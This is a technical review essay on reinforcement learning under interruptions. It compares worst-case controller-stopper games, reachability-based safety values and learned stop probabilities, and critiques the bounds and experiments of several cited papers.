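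A stopper is less dangerous in this respect, because it can end an episode but can't steer it into unexplored states. Suppose the controller has explored a set of states that its final policy never leaves, and its estimates satisfy the worst-case equation throughout that set. The episode then stays inside the set until it ends, whatever the stopping rule, so the guarantee holds against every stopper even if much of the environment is unexplored. This follows from Anderson and colleagues' argument, although they don't discuss stoppers.

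### Noisy estimates

During training, the entries in the table contain errors. The maximum tends to pick entries that are too high by accident, so ordinary Q-learning overestimates. The minimum causes underestimation because it cuts off errors that push the continuation value above G but keeps those that push it below.

To see how the effects combine, suppose a state has two actions with the same true value, and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The higher estimate is then 1 too high three times out of four and 1 too low otherwise, or 0.5 too high on average. With a stop payoff of 0, the average results are:

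| True continuation value | Ordinary estimate | Correct worst-case value | Worst-case estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| −10 | −9.5 | −10 | −9.5 |

The worst-case learner is exact where continuing is clearly better than stopping, because moderate errors there don't change the minimum of the two values. It's somewhat too pessimistic where the two are about equal. In bad states, where continuing is worse than stopping, it overestimates as much as an ordinary learner does. These are the states a cautious controller most needs to judge correctly.

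The standard remedy for overestimation is double Q-learning, which chooses the best action with one table and takes that action's value from another. In this example, it would remove the error in the bottom row but enlarge the one in the middle row from −0.25 to −0.5, because accidental overestimates would no longer offset the effect of the minimum. All these errors eventually fade with a table and a shrinking learning rate, but they can persist with a constant learning rate or a neural network.

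### When there are too many states for a table

A robot with a dozen joints has too many states to list in a table. A common solution is to describe each state by a few features, φ₁(s), φ₂(s) and so on, and estimate its value as a weighted sum of them. The learner then adjusts the weights w instead of separate table entries.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy developed such a method for ordinary optimal stopping, where a process runs by itself and the only decision is when to end it for the highest reward. Since there are no other actions, one estimate per state is enough. Writing Q̂(s) for the weighted sum, the update is:

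w ← w + η φ(s) [ r + γ max{ G(s'), Q̂(s') } − Q̂(s) ]

The weights provably converge if the learner takes its data from simulated runs of the process. They may not converge if it picks states in some other way, so a designer can't freely concentrate training on the states that look most dangerous.

This was unusual, because Q-learning with features is unstable in general, and its estimates may oscillate forever. The proof for tables uses the largest error anywhere. With features, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy instead use a root-mean-square error that gives more weight to states the process visits often. The stopping update still shrinks this error, because the alternative to continuing is a fixed number, G(s'). A maximum over several learned values can increase the error, which breaks the argument. Suppose the controller takes one action 1% of the time, and the estimate for that action is off by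 1 in every state while the others are exact. The root-mean-square error is only 0.1. If the faulty action looks best everywhere, the next update with γ = 0.9 gives every estimate an error of 0.9, so the root-mean-square error becomes nine times as large.

Mguni adapts the method to the game between controller and stopper. With the same notation, the printed update is:

w ← w + γ φ(s) [ max over a of R(s,a) + γ min{ Q̂(s'), G(s') } − Q̂(s) ]

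R(s,a) is the immediate reward. The γ in front of φ(s) should be a step size, and its subscript is probably missing. In an earlier paper, *Approximate Solutions to Optimal Stopping Problems*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy write γ with a subscript for the step size and α for the discount factor.

A more serious problem is that the update tracks one value per state instead of Q(s,a), and its maximum covers only the immediate reward, so it ignores how an action affects the next state. In the four-option example, the printed update would always use 5, the largest first reward. If the simulation tried the four options equally often, the second term would average 0.9 × (0 + 0 − 8 + 0)/4 = −1.8, and the estimate for the starting state would settle at 3.2, while the correct continuation value is 1. The update also needs the rewards of actions the controller didn't take, although Mguni presents the method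 as one that needs only observed rewards. Even with correct state values, the controller would need a model of the environment to know which state each action leads to.

None of this affects the tabular algorithm above, which keeps a separate estimate for each action and follows from Mguni's equation for the value of the game.

### What the error bounds guarantee

Mguni proves that the weights converge to a fixed point. Applying one exact update to a weighted sum of features usually gives a function that isn't a weighted sum of those features, so one takes the closest weighted sum instead. At the fixed point, these two steps return the original function.

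Two bounds limit how far this result can be from the truth. Each multiplies the smallest error that any choice of weights could achieve by a factor that depends on γ:

| Quantity | Factor | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the estimated continuation value | 1/√(1 − γ²) | 2.3 | 7.1 |
| Shortfall from the value of the game | 2/((1 − γ)√(1 − γ²)) | 46 | 1,418 |

The first bound is fairly useful. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's earlier paper had a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The second bound is often too loose to be useful. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99, and the best weights leave an error of 0.1, the bound allows a shortfall of 142, but no policy can earn more than 100 in total.

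The second bound also applies only when both players rely on the learned estimate. A stopper who plays better than the estimate allows could reduce the controller's return further, so the bound doesn't guarantee a minimum return against the worst stop.

For the proof, Mguni refers to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's theorem, with the maximum replaced by a minimum. Their theorem is about a process that nobody controls, and it carries over to the printed update only because the maximum there is a fixed number for each state, which reduces the problem to ordinary stopping. The bounds therefore support using features to find the best stopping rule against a fixed policy, but they don't show that a controller can safely learn its own actions the same way.

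Mguni reports no experiments. In the nearest test, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy applied their own method, which has a stopper but no controller, to an invented financial contract. The holder can cash it in at the end of any day and receives a stock's current price divided by its price 100 days earlier. The bank that sells the contract can't control when the holder will cash it in, so it has to treat the holder as a worst-case stopper who will choose the timing that costs the bank most.

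The state of this problem consists of 100 daily prices, which were represented to the learner by 16 features, such as the period's highest and lowest returns and how long ago they occurred. After a million updates, the learned rule earned an average of 1.282 over 10,000 simulated runs, compared with 1.238 for the best simple rule, which cashes in once the payoff passes a fixed threshold. A bank that expected customers to use the simple rule would have set its price about 4% too low. The result shows that the method can find damaging stopping times in a large problem, but not that a controller can learn to defend against them.

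### How much data it takes

One way to stay within the proven theory is to hold the controller's policy fixed, learn its worst-case value with features, improve the policy and repeat. While the policy is fixed, the stopper faces an ordinary problem of minimising the controller's total reward. *Zap Q-Learning for Optimal Stopping Time Problems* (Chen, Devraj and colleagues, 2019) formulates optimal stopping this way, with a running cost in place of the reward, so its target already contains the minimum.

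They also explain that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's method can be slow because it uses the same step size for all weights, although some combinations of weights receive much weaker corrections than others. The error after n updates can then shrink more slowly than 1/√n, the rate at which quadrupling the data halves the error. Their alternative, Zap Q-learning, estimates how strongly the corrections depend on the weights and rescales each step accordingly. They prove that it converges with linear features, provided the weights stay bounded.

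*A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* bounds the error after T steps for a version of temporal difference learning that keeps the weights within a fixed range. The average squared error falls roughly as 1/√T with a constant step size of 1/√T, and roughly as 1/T with a shrinking step size. Choosing the shrinking step size requires knowing a property of the features that the designer would have to estimate from data.

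Such results are more recent for a controller and an opponent that learn together. Lee derives limits of this kind for tabular minimax Q-learning in games where the opponent sees the controller's action before replying. The analysis uses a constant step size and assumes that each sample is independent of the last, whereas a robot's next state depends on its current one. *Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game*, a 2025 paper on a variant for larger problems, still calls this kind of analysis "largely underexplored" and uses linear features in its own.

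All these results assume a zero-sum game, in which the opponent gains exactly what the controller loses. A supervisor with a stop button usually has other aims. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, derive error bounds for games in which one player leads, the other follows, and their interests may partly agree. The minimum in the worst-case target would be wrong for such a follower, who might sometimes let a good run continue.

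## The case for applying worst-case timing to safety alone

A controller trained against a stopping adversary guards its reward at every moment, even when a stop could do no more than lower its score. Reward adds up over time, so later gains can make up for a bad moment, but nothing a robot does later makes up for hitting someone. Researchers who work on robot safety therefore mostly let the adversary choose when to measure safety, and leave the reward unchanged.

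The safety value of a state is the lowest safety margin g(s) from that state onward. Suppose the margin is a robot's distance from the top of a staircase. The robot is 4 metres away and can cut its speed by 1 metre per step before each move. If it is travelling at 3 metres per step, it rolls 2 metres, then 1, and stops 1 metre from the edge, so the safety value is 1. At 4 metres per step, it rolls 3, 2 and 1 metres and ends up 2 metres past the edge, so the safety value is −2, even though the current margin is 4 in both cases.

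The theory comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that identifies the states from which a system can avoid failure. Its classical methods solve a differential equation on a grid. In their survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) put the practical limit at six state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, six variables need a trillion points, and 18 would need 10³⁶. Reinforcement learning is attractive here because it needs no grid.

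### A stopping game without rewards

The safety value is a special case of the controller-stopper game. Set every reward to zero, γ to 1, and the stop payoff to the margin, so that G(s) = g(s). The two players then fight over

V(s) = max over π, min over τ, of E[ g(s_τ) ]

If nothing is random, the stopper can predict the whole run and ends it at the lowest margin, so V(s) is exactly the safety value. The recursive equation becomes

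V(s) = min { g(s), max over a of V(s') }

This is the worst-case target for rewards with nothing left to add up.

A positive value guarantees safety only if the system has no randomness or the calculation covers every possible disturbance. Suppose the margin is 1 now, and a coin toss will change it permanently to 3 or −1. A stopper who can't foresee the toss gets 1 by stopping now and 1 on average by waiting, so the value is 1, even though half of all runs end in failure. Only a stopper who could foresee the toss could achieve 0, the average of each run's lowest margin.

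Setting g to 1 in safe states and 0 in failures avoids this problem. The same recursion, with an average over next states, then gives the probability of never failing, which is 0.5 in the example. Foresight no longer helps the opponent, because the rule "stop at the first failure" needs no knowledge of the future. Ganai and colleagues describe methods that learn the complement of this probability, the chance of failing. However, the result no longer shows how close the robot came to failing.

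### Repairing the update

Setting γ to 1 removes the property that made learning stable. For a single safe state with a margin of 1, where the robot can stay forever, the equation is V = min{1, V}, which every number up to 1 satisfies. A learner that starts with an estimate of −5 gets a target of −5 and never improves, although the true value is 1. Two different estimates below 1 stay the same distance apart after an update, so the update isn't a contraction. With exact calculations, one could start every estimate at its margin and work down to the right answer. But a neural network makes errors in both directions, and an estimate that falls too low can stay there.

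Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced the standard repair. In the notation used here, the new target is

(1 − γ) g(s) + γ min { g(s), max over a' of Q(s',a') }

With probability 1 − γ, the episode ends now and only the current margin counts. Otherwise, the opponent may still wait for a lower margin. Each round of updates now reduces the gap between any two tables of estimates to at most γ times its previous size. In the one-state example with γ = 0.99, an estimate that starts at −5 becomes positive after 179 updates and approaches 1.

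Fisac and colleagues checked Q-learning with this target against analytic and numerical solutions. They then used it to learn safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, three times the limit of the grid methods. According to Ganai and colleagues, the test problems included a lunar lander and a jumping half-cheetah, and all were deterministic. The experiments showed that a learner could approximate the safety value, but they did not test how a robot should combine that value with a task.

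The repair also changes the meaning of the value, because a distant crash counts for less. Suppose the margin is 1 at every step until an unavoidable crash k steps away, after which it stays at −1. The discounted value is 1 − 2γᵏ. This is positive, so the state looks safe, when the crash is at least 7 steps away with γ = 0.9, 69 with γ = 0.99, or 693 with γ = 0.999. Designers therefore usually raise γ towards 1 during training, although this slows learning.

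*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also objects that Fisac and colleagues insert the discount ad hoc. In a later paper from the same research group, *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026), El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues instead discount the margin itself, so that a margin t steps away counts as γᵗg. Because γᵗ is positive, the margin keeps its sign, and a crash remains negative however far away it is. They prove that the corresponding update is a contraction and that its only solution is this discounted value.

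Discounting preserves the sign of the margin but not its size. If a robot can stay safe forever, its discounted margins shrink towards zero, so its value is 0 whether it has a centimetre of clearance or a kilometre. With γ = 0.99, a crash with a margin of −1 that is 500 steps away has a value of −0.007, and a neural network would have to be very accurate to tell that from 0.

El-Hajj and colleagues tested the method with a neural network on two small problems. In the first, a point mass had to reach a target. It can do this from anywhere, so there was no boundary between success and failure to check. In the second, a car moving at constant speed had to steer around an obstacle, and the learned boundary of the safe region closely matched a reference solution. But with their settings, a car heading straight for the obstacle can still turn away unless it is within about 1.1 metres of the centre.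 Every unavoidable crash is therefore less than about a second away, and such crashes are the easiest to recognise under discounting. The training also used a known model of the car, and whether the method always converges with a neural network is still an open question.

Discounted safety updates are still in use. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses one and adds an opponent that chooses the worst disturbance.

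### Looking further ahead

All these methods also share a practical weakness. As in ordinary Q-learning, each update looks only one step ahead, so news of a fall has to pass through a hundred rounds of error-prone estimates if the mistake happened a hundred steps earlier. λ-Reachability, the method of Chen and colleagues, looks a random number of steps ahead instead. With the signs reversed to match the convention here, training works as follows:

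1. Draw a number of steps n, which is 1/(1 − λ) on average. With λ = 0.99 that is 100 steps.
2. Find the lowest margin the robot recorded over those n steps.
3. With probability δⁿ, also compare it with the estimated safety value of the state where the steps end, and keep the lower number. Otherwise ignore that estimate.
4. Move the estimate for the starting state towards the result.

In Fisac's version, γ must be below 1 for stability and close to 1 for accuracy. Using two parameters separates these requirements. Any δ below 1 makes the update a contraction, and the solution approaches the true safety value as λ approaches 1, even if δ is fixed.

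Each round of the new update multiplies the largest possible error by δ(1 − λ)/(1 − λδ). With both parameters at 0.99, this factor is about 0.5, compared with 0.99 for the older update with γ = 0.99. In the example of the unavoidable crash, the value becomes positive only when the crash is at least 167 steps away, compared with 69 under the older update. The separation isn't complete, because with λ = 0.99 but δ = 0.5 the distance falls to 70 steps.

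Chen and colleagues tested the method on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. The robot walked on flat ground, on slopes and stairs, and among moving obstacles, while random disturbances pushed it towards unsafe states. The researchers also pushed the real robot and threw balls at it. The baseline was Fisac's discounted update, with γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99. In the table, "warning time" is the share of the time before a failure during which the safety value already predicted the failure. "Missed danger" is the share of states leading to a failure that the method classified as safe.

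| Task | Warning time, λ-Reachability | Warning time, baseline | Missed danger, λ-Reachability | Missed danger, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, simulated | 99.98% | 22.05% | 0.21% | 49.31% |
| Rough ground, simulated | 97.92% | 21.94% | 6.49% | 59.68% |
| Obstacles, simulated | 99.40% | 22.61% | 6.12% | 60.47% |
| Flat ground, real robot | 80.91% | 62.07% | 20.31% | 45.21% |
| Thrown balls, real robot | 73.59% | 13.52% | 30.54% | 72.20% |

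A method that always raised the alarm would score perfectly on both measures. The squared error of the safety value would penalise such a method, and it also favours λ-Reachability, which had an error of 0.09 against the baseline's 1.04 on simulated flat ground, but only 0.13 against 0.18 among simulated obstacles. The long look-ahead clearly matters, because the results were close to the baseline's with λ = 0, which looks one step ahead. Training lasted only 2,000 steps, so the comparison mostly shows which method learns faster, not which would be more accurate in the end.

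On the real robot, λ = 0.5, an average look-ahead of only two steps, gave the best warning time on flat ground. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensors make long predictions unreliable. Even the better method missed 20% to 31% of dangerous states on hardware, a high rate for something meant to certify safety. A plain supervised learner, trained on the lowest margin recorded in each finished run, did about as well or better on most measures. Chen and colleagues considered it impractical because it needs complete episodes, which are often unavailable outside a controlled test.

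### Putting reward back

λ-Reachability evaluates a finished policy, so it can warn of a fall but doesn't choose an action to prevent one. The usual next step is a safety filter. The robot follows its task policy as long as the safety value of the proposed action is acceptable, and otherwise a backup policy takes over.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) points out that filters can make a robot jitter. If the task policy doesn't account for safety, it keeps heading for the boundary and the filter keeps pulling it back. Training the controller with the filter running can avoid this. A perfect filter that blocks only unsafe actions leaves an ordinary learning problem, so the controller can still learn the best safe policy, but the filter has to exist before training starts.

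Rao and colleagues learn safety and reward together. Their full method includes an opponent that disturbs the robot after seeing its action. Without that opponent, the method keeps two tables. Y(s,a) is the safety value of the controller's current policy π after action a, in Fisac's discounted form:

Y(s,a) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min { g(s), E[ Y(s',π(s')) ] }

Q(s,a) is the joint value, from which the controller chooses its actions:

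Q(s,a) = (1 − γ) min { r, g(s) } + γ min { r + E[ max over a' of Q(s',a') ], Y(s,a) }

If g(s) and Y(s,a) are large, neither minimum has any effect, and the second equation reduces to ordinary Q-learning. If the action leads to danger, Y(s,a) is low and caps the value of everything the robot could earn afterwards.

The size of the cap depends on the units of the margin, so the designer multiplies every margin by a constant K. To see why, suppose a robot commits itself to one of three jobs. (The numbers are illustrative.) Two keep its margin at 1 and pay 0.5 and 0.8 per step. The third pays 1 per step but starts with a shortcut that takes the margin to −1 for one step. With γ = 0.9, the results are:

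| Job | Ordinary value | Joint value, K = 1 | Joint value, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, pays 0.5 per step | 5 | 0.95 | 5 |
| Safe, pays 0.8 per step | 8 | 0.98 | 8 |
| Shortcut, pays 1 per step | 10 | −0.62 | −17 |

An ordinary learner takes the shortcut, and the joint learner avoids it with both K = 1 and K = 20. But with K = 1 the cap also shrinks the difference between the two safe jobs, so a small estimation error could reverse their order. With K = 20 the cap has no effect wherever the robot is safe.

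This is a controller-stopper game with an unusual stop payoff. Rao and colleagues prove that the joint policy maximises

min over τ, of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1) + γ^τ G(s_τ) ]

where G(s) = (1 − γ) min{r, g(s)} + γY(s,π(s)). A stop therefore leaves the controller with a payoff based on its own safety value. If K is large and the policy is safe, this payoff is higher than anything the robot could still earn, so the opponent gains nothing by stopping. The opponent benefits from a stop only when the policy is heading for trouble. Mguni's stopper, with a fixed payoff of zero, would interrupt every profitable job.

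The learned payoff creates a circular dependence. Y depends on the policy, the policy depends on Q, and Q depends on Y. Each update is a contraction if the other table stays fixed, but the combined update may not be. Suppose two actions, one safe and one unsafe, have joint values of 5.00 and 5.01. A change of 0.02 can switch the policy from one to the other, which makes Y jump.

Rao and colleagues therefore let Y learn faster than Q, with the ratio of Y's step size to Q's growing without limit. For example, the nth update could use a step size of 1/n^0.6 for Y and 1/n for Q. By the 10,000th update, Y's step size is about 40 times as large, so Y has nearly settled on the safety of the current policy before Q changes much. Ties between actions are still a problem because they leave no single policy whose safety Y can settle on, and much of the proof deals with this case.

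### What the guarantees require

For a finite table, the theorems say that once the joint values rank safe and unsafe actions correctly, learning preserves that ranking. In the limit, the controller earns as much as any policy that never leaves the safe region. The conditions are demanding:

- The table must already be close to a correct ranking, with clearly negative values for actions that could lead out of the safe region. A table of zeros doesn't qualify.
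- Y must be negative for every such action. Under discounting this can fail if the crash is far away, as in the 69-step example. It can also fail if a crash is possible but unlikely, because Y averages over next states.
- K must be at least (2 − γ)R/((1 − γ)m), where R is the highest reward per step and m is the lowest safety value, before scaling, that any correctly ranked policy has in the safe region. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and m = 0.1, K must be at least 1,010. With m = 0.01 it must be 10,100.

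If m is zero, no finite K is enough, although the lost reward may still shrink as K grows. I expect m to usually be zero for real robots, since positions vary continuously and some safe states lie right at the edge. Very large values of K can make training numerically unstable, and Rao and colleagues advise setting K as high as practical.

None of this makes training safe, because the guarantee covers only the policy that a correctly ranked table produces. Rao and colleagues state that safety throughout training would also need a safe starting point and a safe way to explore. With neural networks, the strict guarantee does not hold even after training.

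Their experiments used a neural-network version called JointSAC in 11 simulated tasks, with an opponent that disturbed the robot. Some tasks required it to stay upright, and eight set a speed limit. Rao and colleagues trained each method five times and ran 300 test episodes per trained controller. They compared JointSAC with a safety filter and with three methods that limit the average cost of violations. Two of those, PPO-Lag and SAC-Lag, penalise violations with a weight that the algorithm adjusts during training. The table gives return and average cost per episode for five of the tasks:

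| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | PPO-Lag | SAC-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 / 0.03 | 1,170 / 0.00 | 1,074 / 0.97 | 755 / 0.40 |
| Walker | 2,870 / 0.00 | 973 / 0.00 | 3,963 / 0.25 | 701 / 0.27 |
| Ant, speed limit (v0) | 941 / 0.00 | 674 / 0.05 | 113 / 0.89 | 1,252 / 0.12 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit (v0) | 1,783 / 0.00 | 986 / 0.01 | 2,214 / 152.87 | 2,256 / 0.15 |
| Walker, speed limit (v0) | 1,842 / 0.01 | 547 / 0.35 | 1,583 / 1.56 | 462 / 0.76 |

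JointSAC had the highest return in six of the 11 tasks. In four of the other five, the method with a higher return also had more violations. In the fifth, balancing a pendulum, JointSAC scored 999.4 and two methods scored the maximum of 1,000. JointSAC had a higher return than the safety filter in every task except the pendulum, often two or three times as high. The two were closer on safety, and each had an average cost of 0.00 in seven tasks.

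The worst result was an average of 0.03 on Hopper, with a standard deviation of 0.08 across the five trained controllers. That is about as large as the standard deviation can be with that average, so one controller probably caused nearly all the violations. If each violation counts as 1, that controller failed in about one episode in six. A near-zero average can include a bad training run, so anyone using the method would need to test the particular controller they intend to deploy.

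### What a margin leaves out

Everything so far depends on the margin function g. Small errors in g are tolerable because if every margin is accurate to within 5 centimetres, so is the lowest one. But if g omits a hazard, such as a glass door, worst-case timing will not reveal it. Rao and colleagues list this as a limitation because their method assumes a well-defined, continuous margin and full knowledge of the state, which are hard to provide outside a laboratory.

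The scale of g matters too, at least with Fisac's discounting. In the earlier example, an unavoidable crash with a margin of −1 looked safe from 69 or more steps away. With a margin of −0.1, it would look safe from 10 or more steps away, and with −10, only from 239 or more. Chen and colleagues had to combine balance, distance to the obstacle and physical contact into one number for their collision task, which requires deciding how many degrees of tilt are as bad as a near miss.

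The safety value also does little to encourage recovery. If a robot is lying on the floor with a margin of −5, its lowest margin from now on is −5 whether it gets up or stays there, so the safety value gives it no reason to get up. Ganai and colleagues note the general problem that a controller already in an unsafe state may never return to a safe one.

For anyone worried about interruptions, the most important thing the safety value leaves out is unfinished work. A maintenance robot might take a pump apart, for a reward of −3, and put it back together, for a reward of 10. No step endangers anyone, so the safety value stays positive and the robot starts the job. If the power fails halfway through, the pump is left in pieces. A designer could declare a dismantled pump unsafe by giving it a negative margin. But the robot would then never open a pump, however reliable the power supply, because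 a temporary negative margin makes the safety value negative even if the margin later recovers. Mguni's controller with a stop payoff of zero would not start the job either.

### Budgets that hold at every step

An anytime constraint allows a temporary dip but limits its depth by setting a budget for accumulated cost. The controller must stay within the budget at every step of every possible run while earning as much reward as it can. The usual constraint in reinforcement learning is weaker because it limits only the average total cost. With a budget of 10, a policy that accumulates a cost of 0 in half its runs and 20 in the other half satisfies the average constraint but not the anytime one. Checking only the final total is also weaker if the controller can recover costs. A project that spends 8 and later gets 5 back ends at 3, within a budget of 5, but exceeds that budget along the way.

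One can turn this into a safety problem by defining the margin as the budget minus the cost so far. The state then has to include the cost so far, because two robots in the same place should act differently if one has accumulated a cost of 2 and the other a cost of 9. Ganai and colleagues describe a related method that gives the controller its remaining cost budget as an extra input. Its developers used it to keep a simulated F-16 from hitting the ground in a low-altitude corridor.

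The extra input makes the problem larger. With 101 possible levels of spending, 1,000 states become 101,000 combinations. If costs have many digits, even planning can become intractable, because choosing the most valuable set of jobs that fits a budget is the knapsack problem, which has no known efficient exact method.

An anytime constraint on the running total of reward does protect unfinished work. In the earlier example with four reward sequences, a controller whose total may never fall below −2 takes the steady option, as it would against Mguni's stopper. If the limit is −3, it can lose 3 first to earn 10 later. The maintenance robot could likewise open the pump, but not start a second job before finishing the first. Someone still has to choose the limit, and whether a loss of 3 is acceptable depends partly on how often the power fails.

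## The case for estimating how likely a stop is

Suppose a repair job gives a reward of −3 at the start and 10 at the end. It is worth starting if the power rarely fails, but not if it fails most days. A worst-case controller ignores this difference. The alternative is to treat a stop as a chance event, estimate its probability from experience, and maximise the average return.

### A constant chance of a stop

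Suppose the episode ends after every step with probability p, whatever the controller does, and the controller then receives G(s'). The target for Q-learning becomes

r + γ [ (1 − p) max over a' of Q(s',a') + p G(s') ]

This is a weighted average of the continuation value and the stop payoff, whereas the worst-case target is the lower of the two. If G is zero, the target is the ordinary one with a discount factor of γ(1 − p), which is about 0.98 when γ = 0.99 and the chance of a stop is 1%. An existing Q-learning program can therefore account for random stops by changing only its discount factor. If G isn't zero, the program also adds γpG(s') to each reward.

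Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, trace the idea of interpreting γ as a survival probability to a 1970 book by Cyrus Derman. They prove that maximising a discounted sum of rewards over an endless episode is equivalent to maximising a plain sum over an episode that survives each step with probability γ. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025) uses the same equivalence to define training episodes of random length.

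As Ribera Borrell and colleagues point out, discounting and random stopping are equivalent only on average. For a robot that earns 1 per step with γ = 0.99, the discounted sum is always 100. The undiscounted sum up to a random stop also averages 100, but its standard deviation is 99.5, and about one run in ten ends within 10 steps. A designer who worries about these short runs will need to do more than lower the discount factor.

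How good does the estimate of p have to be? In the earlier example with four reward sequences, let p be the chance of a stop after the first reward. Investing is then worth 6 − 9p and the steady option 1.9 − 0.9p, so investing is better as long as p is below about 0.51. Five attempts without a stop would already give 95% confidence that p is below about 0.45. Even if two of 20 attempts ended early, the 95% confidence interval would run from 1% to 32%, which is a poor estimate but good enough for this decision. (These calculations are illustrative, like the others below that use the four sequences.)

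The delivery drone that risks 1,000 on each shortcut is a harder case. Its decision changes at a failure rate of one in 200, and it would take about 600 flights without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is lower. So the amount of data needed depends on how far the true rate is from the rate at which the decision changes. I think this is the strongest argument for estimation, because many everyday decisions resemble the repair job more than the drone.

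### Learning what makes an observer stop the episode

A constant p is a poor model of a passenger who stops the car because of how it drives. Tennenholtz and colleagues give every action in every state a cost c, which the controller doesn't know in advance. The chance that the observer ends the episode at step h is

ρ(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_h − b), where ρ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The number b represents the observer's patience. In the simulated tests, b was 6 and each mistake had a cost of 1, so the chance of a stop at each step was 0.25% before any mistakes, 4.7% after three and 50% after six. Costs can also be negative, so good behaviour can make up for earlier mistakes. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this model a termination Markov decision process.

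The chance of a stop depends on the whole history, which an ordinary Markov decision process doesn't allow. But if the costs are known, the accumulated cost C is the only part of the history that matters. Adding C to the state turns the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process, with a discount factor of 1 − ρ(C − b) that falls as the observer becomes more annoyed.

The controller estimates the costs by finding the values that make the recorded stops and non-stops most likely. The error bound for an action's cost in a given state shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the controller has tried that action in that state.

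The evidence is weak where stops are very rare or almost certain, because one more mistake then hardly changes the probability. With b = 6, the first mistake raises the chance of a stop from 0.25% to 0.67%, while the seventh raises it from 50% to 73%. In the bound, the data needed for a given accuracy is proportional to the reciprocal of the curve's slope at the flattest point a run can reach. This reciprocal is 4 in the middle of the curve, about 400 before any mistakes with b = 6, and about 22,000 with b = 10. Supporters of worst-case planning can fairly argue that this supports their case, since estimation is hardest for the rarest stops.

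### Optimism about stops

A learner also has to decide what to assume about costs it hasn't yet measured well. Tennenholtz and colleagues assume that they are low, though a cautious designer might assume the opposite. A controller that wrongly believes overtaking annoys the passenger will stop overtaking and never collect the data that would correct the mistake, whereas one that wrongly believes overtaking is harmless will learn from the rides that the passenger ends early.

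This makes sense when a stop only cuts a ride short, but not when it means an engine failure over a lake. The method guarantees that its average shortfall per episode, compared with the best policy, falls roughly as 1/√K after K episodes. The guarantee is loose, since doubling the maximum episode length multiplies the bound by about 19.

For larger problems, Tennenholtz and colleagues developed TermPG, which uses neural networks and adjusts the policy directly instead of learning a table of Q-values. Each round of training works as follows:

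1. Run the current policy and record where the observer stops it.
2. Cut the recordings into overlapping windows of recent steps, and label each window by whether it ended in a stop.
3. Train three networks on different samples of these windows to predict the stops from a sum of costs.
4. For each step, take the lowest of the three cost estimates, and add these up over the window.
5. Give the policy this sum as an extra input, use the matching survival probability as the discount factor, and improve the policy.

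The windows, usually 30 steps long, assume that the observer forgets older mistakes. (The sum is then no longer a complete summary, because the controller would also need to know when each mistake will drop out of the window.)

### How well learned stops work

The main test was a driving game on a five-lane road, where the controller earned reward for overtaking. In one version, a simulated passenger disliked the car collecting coins. The controller observed the coins but had to learn from the stops to avoid them.

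The other version used data from five people, who watched recordings of good and bad driving and stopped them whenever they felt "continual discomfort", often because the car kept changing lanes for no reason. The researchers trained a predictor on the resulting 512 stops and used it to simulate the passenger while the controller learned.

They also used four games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and invented a dislike for each. In Space Invaders, for example, the observer disliked bullets narrowly missing the ship. The table shows average reward over five training runs:

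| Task | Ignores stops | Fixed penalty per stop | TermPG | TermPG, constant discount | TermPG, no optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, coins | 5.3 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Driving, human data | 4.9 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 8.8 |
| Space Invaders | 5.2 | 7.6 | 9.7 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Seaquest | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 0.5 | 8.2 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Asterix | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

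TermPG did better than both simpler methods in every task, although the differences were small in Asterix and with the human data. It also beat a policy with a memory of past steps but no estimate of the costs. Using the survival probability as the discount factor helped in every task, while optimism helped in only four of the six. TermPG performed almost as well when it assumed a window half or twice the true length. Training it took 67% longer than training the method that ignores stops.

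Adding a penalty for estimated annoyance at every step raised the result with human data from 8.3 to 11.8 but lowered the result with coins from 8.7 to 6.0. A designer would have to test the penalty on each task.

These conditions were favourable for estimation because stops were common enough to learn from and, in the five tasks with invented dislikes, the observer followed the same logistic model that the learner assumed. The experiments did not include a controller trained against a worst-case stopper, so they can't show which approach is better.

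### Later work on stops that depend on behaviour

When the policy affects how long an episode lasts, some standard learning formulas are no longer correct. Methods that adjust a policy directly often average over the states it visits. Ribera Borrell and colleagues show that this average must be multiplied by the expected length of an episode. Leaving that factor out changes the size of the learning steps during training. In a task where a car had to reach a hilltop, episodes shrank from about 10,000 steps to about 100, so the effective learning rate rose about a hundredfold. With the correct formula, learning was faster in most tests, and about twice as fast in a molecular simulation. (The episodes in these tests ended when the controller reached its goal, not because of a fault.)

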